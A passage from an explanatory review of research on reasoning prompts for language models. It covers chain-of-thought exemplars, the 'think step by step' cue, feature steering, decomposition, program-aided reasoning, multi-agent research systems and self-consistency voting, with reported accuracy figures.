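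| Reasoning in the exemplars | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but on topic and in order | 39.5% |
| Words and numbers out of order | 23.1% |
| Words and numbers from another problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues say invalid exemplars kept 80–90% of the performance across their measures. The share is lower if we count only the gain over answer-only exemplars. On GSM8K, invalid exemplars kept 24 of the 33 points of accuracy gained with valid ones, or 73%. The nine-point loss is not trivial, but relevance and order mattered more than validity. When the model reached a correct answer after invalid exemplars, its own reasoning was nearly always sound, so it had not copied the faulty logic.

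Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, reached a similar result with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. On GSM8K, the model scored 10.1% with answer-only exemplars and 27.4% with exemplars that included normal reasoning. It scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers, 24.4% when the equations were false (such as 5 + 3 = 7), and 10.0% when the equations had no words around them. Removing the words therefore lowered accuracy more than making the equations false. Wang and colleagues object that many of these altered exemplars were not really wrong, because the questions had changed to match.

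The results were very different when the task was to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A typical exemplar reasons that the player plays basketball and the action belongs to basketball, so the sentence is plausible. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put the wrong sport in the reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% for answer-only exemplars. On this task, the exemplars seem to have taught the model to check whether the player's sport matches the action's. False sums did little damage because PaLM could already add.

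When Zhang and colleagues shuffled solutions between exemplars, so that each was paired with the wrong question, accuracy on their simpler arithmetic set fell from 91.7% to 73.8%. This is a much smaller loss than the hair example would suggest, even though the reasoning was again about something else. The irrelevant exemplars in the table differed in using random numbers, and so ended in the wrong answer to Leah's question, but the shuffled solutions were wrong for their questions too. The importance of relevance may therefore depend on the problems or on how the mismatch arises.

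Giving each solution another exemplar's final answer lowered accuracy far more, to 17.0%, compared with 33.8% for answer-only exemplars. The model may have learned from the prompt not only how to lay out a solution but also that an answer need not follow from the working.

For arithmetic, the best interpretation is that the exemplars mostly prompt the model to write connected steps about the question and end with the result, and that it learned how to do the steps during training. Wang and colleagues found support for this in Flan-PaLM, which had already been trained on chains of thought for such tasks. Its performance hardly changed under any of their alterations to the exemplars.

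These experiments change only the prompt and let the model write any reasoning, so they don't show whether the model uses the steps it writes. To test that, researchers have to edit the model's own reasoning.

### Exemplars for stronger models

By 2025, many models wrote out reasoning steps without needing worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples still helped on GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH. The models tested included the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

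Much of the exemplars' apparent benefit on GSM8K came from the scoring. Standard software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it sometimes marked a correct boxed answer wrong. Models that had seen exemplars were more likely to finish in the expected form. Even exemplars with everything blanked out except "So the answer is" improved the score. When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, prompts without exemplars did as well or better in most cases.

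Choosing exemplars by complexity, similarity or diversity made little difference. Solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked better than traditional exemplars, but rarely better than no exemplars. Replacing half the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX" did not hurt the performance of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Weaker and older models, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, still gained substantially from exemplars, which fits the results from 2022.

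Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore exemplars seems too strong, given their own error counts. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3.1 made 183 mistakes without exemplars and 182 with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The exemplars therefore changed the result on 183 questions, about half for the better and half for the worse. Their presence affected what the model wrote, even if their content taught it nothing.

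The experiments cover only mathematics, on models without the long-reasoning training of o1 and its successors. Cheng and colleagues leave open what role exemplars should play for reasoning models.

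## What does "think step by step" add, and does it still help?

If exemplars mostly prompt a model to write connected steps, an instruction alone might do the same. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the instruction "Let's think step by step" on twelve datasets.

Their method calls the model twice. The prompt for the first call is the question followed by the cue:

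> Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left? Let's think step by step.

The model continues with a solution. Software then appends "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the question, cue and solution, calls the model again, and records the first number in the reply. The second call is needed because the prompt has no exemplars to set an answer format that software can read.

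Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. On two sets of single-step problems, accuracy rose about 3 points on one and fell about 3 points on the other. Eight examples with written reasoning worked better than the phrase on GSM8K, reaching 48.7%, but eight with only answers reached just 15.6%. Examples from a different subject worked less well than the phrase. With worked common-sense questions in the prompt, the model solved only 27.0% of MultiArith.

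Some of the gains outside arithmetic depend on the closing phrase used to prompt the model for its answer. On the coin task, where guessing gets about half right, GPT-3 without the cue scored 12.8% when the phrase specified the answer format and 53.8% when it was just "The answer is". With the cue it scored 91.4% and 87.8%, so the gain was 79 points with the first phrase and 34 with the second. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps, the cue raised the score by 42 points with one phrase and lowered it by 2 with the other. The large arithmetic gains were nearly the same with either phrase.

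### What the wording does

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 wordings on MultiArith. The table gives ten of them.

| Words added after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
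| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Nothing | 17.7% |

Adding irrelevant sentences did no better than adding nothing, so extra text before the answer isn't enough to improve accuracy. The 18.7% is hard to interpret because a model that followed that instruction would score badly however well it reasoned.

"First," contains no instruction to reason, but it came within two points of the best wording. The added words came after the label that marks the start of the answer, so the model continued them as if they were the opening of its own reply, and a reply that opens with "First," usually goes on to a first step.

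Kojima and colleagues left open how to search for better wordings automatically. The wording seems to matter less for later models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of asking for reasoning and generally found only slight differences. Plan-and-solve prompting asks for a plan before the solution, so it both changes the wording and splits the problem into parts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends role prompts, such as telling the model that it is a coding assistant, for focusing a model's behaviour and tone. This doesn't necessarily make its reasoning more accurate.

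### Starting the steps without a cue

If the cue mainly gets a solution started, there should be other ways to start one. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, did it by changing the activity inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. The procedure had four steps:

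1. Run the model on 1,000 GSM8K training questions, once with a prompt that asks for steps and once with a prompt that asks for only the answer.
2. Record the features at the first generated token and pick those that differ most between the two prompts.
3. Strengthen each of these features separately under the answer-only prompt, and keep the ones that consistently help.
4. On test questions, strengthen the chosen features for the first token only, then let the model continue as normal.

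In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, strengthening a single feature raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for a prompt that asked for steps. The model wrote an average of 83 tokens with the feature strengthened and 234 with the prompt. In one example, the most likely first tokens were numbers and dollar signs before the change. Afterward, the most likely was "Let", which often opens a worked solution.

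So the model could already solve most of these problems, and intervening at the first token was enough to make it write the solution out. The effect is large partly because the 24.5% baseline came from a prompt that told the model to answer "directly without explanations", an instruction the intervention partly undid.

The evidence is weaker that the ordinary cue works through the same feature. On 200 GSM8K questions, the feature was more active when the prompt asked for steps, but the correlation was only 0.14. A prompt that asked for words like "First" and "Next" but no calculation activated the feature less than the answer-only prompt did, so the feature doesn't just track the vocabulary of worked solutions.

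He and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, suppressing 25 features in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted for steps. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies stayed about as long, so the features evidently do more than lengthen the replies. But suppressing 25 features throughout the reply is a much blunter change than strengthening one at the start, and may have damaged other abilities needed for arithmetic.

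### Where written reasoning helps

Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They don't count this 0.7-point difference as an improvement, because writing the steps takes extra computation that a direct method could have used for several attempts.

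Published comparisons may favour tasks where a method works, so "To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The pattern was the same as in the published results. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the competition problems of MATH, but there was little or no difference on common-sense questions and reading comprehension.

In their account, the successful tasks all have questions that translate naturally into an agreed formal system. Maya's question becomes 3 × 12 − 7. There is no standard notation for a question such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Writing out steps can even lead a model away from the right answer to such questions. Kojima and colleagues asked GPT-3 where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Without the cue, it correctly chose "child's room". With the cue, it reasoned that a child's room is usually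 in a house, and chose "house".

On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, since a question can be counted just because the model's output includes a calculation.

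According to the paper's subtitle, chain of thought helps "mainly" on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, but it also helps on some other tasks. Of 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, common sense or less formal reasoning in ordinary language, 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, where mathematical questions account for most of the gain. But chain of thought also helped on two datasets of questions that take several steps to answer. It improved the results of 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries.

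To find out why steps help with calculation, they separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first turned a word problem into a short Python program. It then either answered directly or worked through the program in writing first. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program instead.

Having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from working through the plan in writing, and the interpreter did better still in most cases. For these models, the written steps therefore served mainly to carry out operations and keep track of the results, which fits the older idea of a scratchpad. This also explains why common-sense questions gain so little, since they have few intermediate results to track.

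### Where it lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where chain-of-thought prompting fails by choosing six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain their thinking. In one, the model sorts ten vehicles into two categories by trial and error. It is told the right answer after each guess and goes through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicts the category for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so the model can look up the right answer from the previous round.

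GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to get every vehicle right when it answered directly, and 12.5 with a chain of thought, where it often never got them all right. Its accuracy stayed at about 80%, which is what the general rule would give, so the written reasoning probably kept causing it to apply that rule. The disadvantage disappeared when the prompt firmly instructed it to match licence plates, so the model could reason its way to the right method but didn't do so by default.

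Another task gives 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and asks whether a new string follows them. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought; guessing would give 50%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a smaller sample, on which GPT-4o had scored 94.0% directly. That 36-point gap is the paper's most dramatic result, but it is between two different models, because o1's reasoning could not be turned off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse with a chain of thought than without. In a third task, recognising faces, accuracy fell by between 2 and 14 points for all six models tested.

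The other three tasks had mixed results. When GPT-4o had to judge whether two statements contradicted each other, a chain of thought raised its accuracy on two of three datasets from just over 50% to about 94%. People, however, become worse at noticing such contradictions when asked to explain them. Human difficulties can therefore suggest where chain of thought might fail, but they don't predict it reliably.

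### Models that already reason

Most of these tests used models that would answer directly if asked to. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary and reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question was asked 25 times with "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer without explanation or thinking.

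| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 points (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 points |

The cue made ordinary models take 35–600% longer to reply and reasoning models 20–80% (10 to 20 seconds) longer. It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points, even though its average accuracy rose. This can happen if a model does much better on hard questions but occasionally misses ones it used to get right every time.

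Even the gains for ordinary models probably overstate what a user would notice, because they were measured against a prompt that forbade reasoning. When given no instruction about reasoning, many of the models still wrote out some steps.

He et al. found the opposite on the same questions, GPQA Diamond. All six of their main models did worse when asked for steps, and most scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A length limit may explain this. One model's replies averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which would happen if the software cut most of them off before the answer. A seventh model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, wrote about 3,600 tokens per question and improved from 34.3% to 42.9%.

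For reasoning models, the practical question has become how much reasoning to pay for. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared accuracy with token use across 151 runs on seven benchmarks. Their measure is:

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A gain of five percentage points for five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even. That threshold is a convention, since a correct answer is worth far more in some uses than in others. The 2025 AIME mathematics exam had the highest average score, and programming problems also scored above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond scored low, although both are difficult. As with prompted reasoning two years earlier, the gains were largest where each step depends on the one before, and small where the model mainly has to recall facts.

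Gains shrank as effort increased. Going from medium to the highest effort added 2.3 points to GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME, which is less than one question out of 30, and cut its score from 8.0 to 3.8. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points at maximum effort. That is only about three questions, so it is better evidence that the extra tokens didn't help than that they hurt. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and they also argue that companies can save money by running models on their own hardware, but the score doesn't depend on hardware prices.

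Other evidence indicates that long reasoning can do harm. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The fall alone is weak evidence of harm, because models write more on questions that are hard for them and are also more likely to get those wrong. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence. On questions about what other people believe or intend, limiting thinking tokens reduced failures, so the extra reasoning caused at least some of them. In the common-sense tests of *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer had been right.

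### What the labs advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to "Avoid chain-of-thought prompts" with reasoning models. It says that asking these models to think step by step is unnecessary because they already reason internally, and that doing so "can sometimes hinder" performance. The small gains for o3-mini and o4-mini and the loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this advice fairly well. OpenAI now files the guide under legacy products, and the guide's examples are o3 and o4-mini, so this may not be the company's advice for GPT-6.2 Astra.

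Anthropic has been less categorical. Its older guide, *extended thinking tips*, said that Claude often does better with "high level instructions to just think deeply about a task" than with prescribed steps, and reserved traditional chain-of-thought prompting for when thinking is off. According to Anthropic's current guide, how deeply a model with always-on thinking reasons depends on both the complexity of the question and the effort setting.

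The current guide still suggests prompts about thinking, but for narrower purposes. One is an instruction to reflect on the results after each tool use. Another is an instruction to "choose an approach and commit to it", meant for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks for too long.

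## How do prompts split a problem into smaller ones?

Exemplars and cues leave the user's question whole. Decomposition methods split it into sub-problems, which the model solves separately or in order.

### Least-to-most prompting

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting often failed on problems harder than its exemplars. To fix this, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model list simpler questions first and then answer them in order. For Maya's pencils, the procedure would be:

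1. The first prompt contains exemplars that split questions into parts, followed by Maya's question. The model replies that it first needs to know how many pencils are in the boxes.
2. The second prompt contains exemplars of solved sub-questions, the facts about Maya, and "How many pencils are in the boxes?" The model answers 36.
3. Software adds that answer to the prompt, followed by the original question, which always comes last. The model subtracts 7 from 36 and answers 29.

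If the sub-questions are q₁, …, qₖ, the model draws each answer aᵢ from p(aᵢ | T, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ), so every earlier answer is part of the input for the next one.

The largest gain came on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The table gives results for OpenAI's Codex. The SCAN results are for its hardest version, where the test sequences are longer than the training ones.

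| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K, two-step problems | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

On SCAN, chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting used the same 14 examples of translated commands. Least-to-most prompting did better because it had eight more examples, which showed how to split a long command into short ones. But Zhou and colleagues wrote the 14 examples to cover everything the commands can mean, so the model only had to combine pieces it had already seen.

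The last-letters task shows why the method works on problems longer than its exemplars. The model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine" gives "ke". The first exemplar works this out from the start. The second adds "learning" to the list and attaches "g" to the first answer to get "keg". These are a base case and a recursive step. For a 12-word list, the model repeats the recursive step, adding one word each time, so no step is harder than the one in the exemplar. The chain-of-thought exemplars used the same two lists but solved each from the start, so a 12-word list needed a much longer solution than any in the prompt. Increasing the number of these exemplars to eight raised accuracy on 12-word lists only to 38.4%.

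On GSM8K overall, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain of thought scored 60.9%. The single example in the prompt had two steps, and least-to-most prompting helped mainly on problems that needed more than two.

### Self-ask and the compositionality gap

In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the sub-questions at the start. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced self-ask. In this method, the model writes one follow-up question, answers it, and then either asks another or gives the final answer. For example, to find out when the writer of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, the model would first ask who wrote the book, answer John Boyne, and then ask when Boyne was born.

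The compositionality gap is the share of multi-part questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each part. Press and colleagues found it in GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it again on four tasks, including authors' birth years. Ordinary models had to answer directly, while reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens first. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek pair is the closer comparison because the two share a base model, and their gaps differed by only ten points.

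Some of the gap may come from unreliable recall. *Composition Collapse* (2026) notes that a model can answer a sub-question correctly once and still fail to recall the same fact in a longer chain. It proposes first checking that the model answers several phrasings of each sub-question the same way, then counting only the failures that remain. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions even when the model had answered both sub-questions correctly.

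### Separate prompts and plans

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of sub-problem its own handler. One prompt, the decomposer, has the model write the next sub-question and name the handler for it. Software sends the sub-question to that handler, adds the reply to the decomposer's prompt and repeats this until the model writes an end marker. A handler can be a prompt with its own examples, a search engine or the decomposer itself. For instance, to reverse a long list, the decomposer splits it in half and calls itself on each half until the pieces have three items.

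Unlike least-to-most prompting, decomposed prompting doesn't need a full list of sub-questions at the start, or sub-questions ordered from easy to hard. To test whether using a separate prompt for each sub-task matters, Khot and colleagues also wrote the same procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. The task was to join the letters at a given position, such as the third, from each word in a list. With separate prompts, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew. The single prompt was less accurate, and the gap widened with longer lists.

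Much of their gain on GSM8K came instead from better scoring. A second prompt that only extracted the final answer from the chain of thought raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6%. The usual software looked for a number after the words "answer is" and missed answers in any other form.

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) use the instruction to make the model split the problem. They replaced "Let's think step by step" with a request to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and carry it out step by step. A longer version also tells the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results. The model writes the plan and the solution in one reply, so no software has to pass it sub-questions.

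With a version of GPT-3, asking for a plan raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 58.2%, and the longer version of the prompt raised it to 59.3%. In a sample of 100 problems, missing steps caused 12 errors with the old cue and 7 with the longer prompt, but misunderstandings caused 27 errors with both. Wording had a larger effect than planning. An instruction to extract the variables first, with no mention of a plan, lowered accuracy to 50.5%.

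### Programs instead of calculations

Program-aided reasoning leaves the arithmetic to an interpreter, which is software that runs code. For Maya's pencils, the model might write:

```
boxes = 3
pencils_per_box = 12
given_away = 7
total = boxes * pencils_per_box
answer = total - given_away
```

The interpreter returns 29. The model itself never writes 36 or 29.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted Codex with exemplars that contained programs but no final answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought. When they replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the chain of thought was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the main problem was arithmetic.

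Writing code alone was not enough to produce the gain. Codex solved only 23.2% of GSM8K when it had to work out the program's result without an interpreter.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced nearly the same method at about the same time. It raised Codex's average accuracy across seven datasets from 56.7% to 68.9%. Some of the largest gains were on questions about financial reports, where the numbers are often in the millions. On one such dataset, FinQA, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 92.0% to 97.2%. Replacing descriptive variable names with letters such as a and b lowered Codex's score on GSM8K from 71.6% to 60.2%. An interpreter treats both kinds of name the same way, so the descriptive names must help the model write the right program.

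An interpreter can't correct a misread question. If the model wrote `total = boxes + pencils_per_box`, the interpreter would correctly calculate 15 − 7 = 8. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% the program had the wrong values, in 33% the wrong calculation, and in 15% both. In the other 5% the answer was right. They also doubted that programs would suit common-sense questions. They had to restrict what the code could do because a generated program might delete files.

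Because the interpreter works only from the program, Lyu and colleagues later proposed using code to make reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed answering sub-questions separately for the same purpose.

### Wrong splits and carried errors

Finding the right way to split a problem can be harder than solving the parts. Zhou and colleagues report that when a person wrote the decomposition, Codex could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. Exemplars that split arithmetic problems also didn't teach the model to split questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

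Even when a prompt splits a problem well, an error in one step carries into the next. In the last-letters task, most errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining, and the next step then started from the wrong string. Accuracy fell from 94.0% with four words to 74.0% with twelve, the drop that a 3% chance of error per extra word would produce.

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing s steps without an error is pˢ. With p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports completing more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.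 With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

They gave each move to a separate model call that saw only what it needed for that move. For each move, software kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, this vote picks the right one with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. Small steps make this possible because software can compare answers to each step before an error spreads. Fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough. But the puzzle is already divided into moves, so the experiment did not involve finding a way to split the problem.

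### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models split problems without a special prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) analysed 400 examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found a common pattern. The model restates the problem, splits it into sub-problems and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer, often several times. In one question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model calculated a total of 3 bolts, then repeatedly reconsidered what "half that much" referred to before answering 3. Such checks could catch misreadings that plans and programs leave uncorrected, although in this case the first reading was right.

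Reasoning models can also take too many steps. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 did so on 60% of questions whose wording gave few clues about which facts to connect. On questions with a clearly bounded chain of facts, the models tested did so less than 20% of the time.

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to complete their work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 research feature in which a lead agent plans a search, writes tasks for subagents and combines their findings. The lead agent and subagents resemble the decomposer and its handlers, but the subagents work in parallel, so they can't build on one another's answers as the steps in least-to-most prompting do. Anthropic found the system a poor fit for tasks whose parts have many dependencies on one another, and considered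 most coding tasks less suitable than research.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude models outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the extra tokens, so the result doesn't show that splitting a task works better than giving one agent the same number of tokens.

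Subagents can also lose the context of the original question. When the lead agent in an early version wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic solved this by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the prompt now recommends one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

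Coordination between agents takes extra turns. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), one multi-agent design averaged 44.3 turns of reasoning and response, 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

Developers have since begun to train models to divide up work. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system in which one model creates subagents as it goes, with different roles and tools, instead of using a fixed set. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 such subagents. Moonshot rewarded the model mainly for performance, with extra rewards for running work in parallel and for finishing, and adjusted the extra rewards during training. Its successor, K2.6, can use up to 300. Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, so the result is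 hard to reproduce.

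## How do methods vote on, check and search among lines of reasoning?

Voting on individual moves kept the million-step Towers of Hanoi run free of errors, while self-consistency votes on whole chains of thought. Other methods have the model check a draft, or search through partial solutions for one worth continuing.

### Voting on the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed three steps:

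1. Put exemplars with reasoning in the prompt, followed by the question.
2. Sample m chains of thought, choosing each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one.
3. Read the final answer from each chain and return the most frequent one.

In symbols, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the answer from chain i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most. Suppose five samples for the question about Maya's pencils come out like this:

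| Sample | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 7 = 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29 | 29 |
| 4 | 3 + 12 = 15, 15 − 7 = 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 + 7 = 43 | 43 |

The method returns the correct answer, 29, which has two votes, even though the other three chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can still win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered.

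The share of votes for 29 estimates the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in 29. Always taking the most probable token produces only one chain. If that chain ends in 31, the model answers 31 every time, even if the chains ending in 29 are more probable in total.

With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. When the prompt used "Let's think step by step" instead of exemplars, self-consistency raised accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%. The gains were smaller on a set of common-sense questions, at 1.7 points, and for a weak 20-billion-parameter model, whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

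Most of the benefit of voting came from varied reasoning. When Wang and colleagues took a vote over 40 orderings of the exemplars, without random sampling, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. A vote over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Weighting each vote by its chain's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

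Forty samples take about 40 times as much computation as one, though five or ten gave most of the gain. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't work for essays.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose the right answer to a question is 29, and a model answers 29 35% of the time, 31 40% of the time, and various other numbers otherwise. A single sample is right 35% of the time, but with enough samples the vote almost always goes to 31.

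*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for questions on which a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that this happened on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA Diamond questions for two small models. Overall accuracy can still rise when voting backfires on most questions, because the gains on the others can be larger. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by up to 40 points on a question the model gets right 60% of the time.

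Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed, and suggested using agreement to measure the model's certainty. On the harder GPQA questions, agreement didn't predict where voting would backfire. Althoubi also cites a result in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because it comes from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version.

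To see how reasoning training affects voting, Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning switched on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them are a. In the pencil example, the wrong answers are 31, 8 and 43, so C = 0. If they had been 31, 31 and 8, C would be 2/6, or one third, and 31 would have tied with 29.

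Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. A higher C should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made wrong answers less common. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

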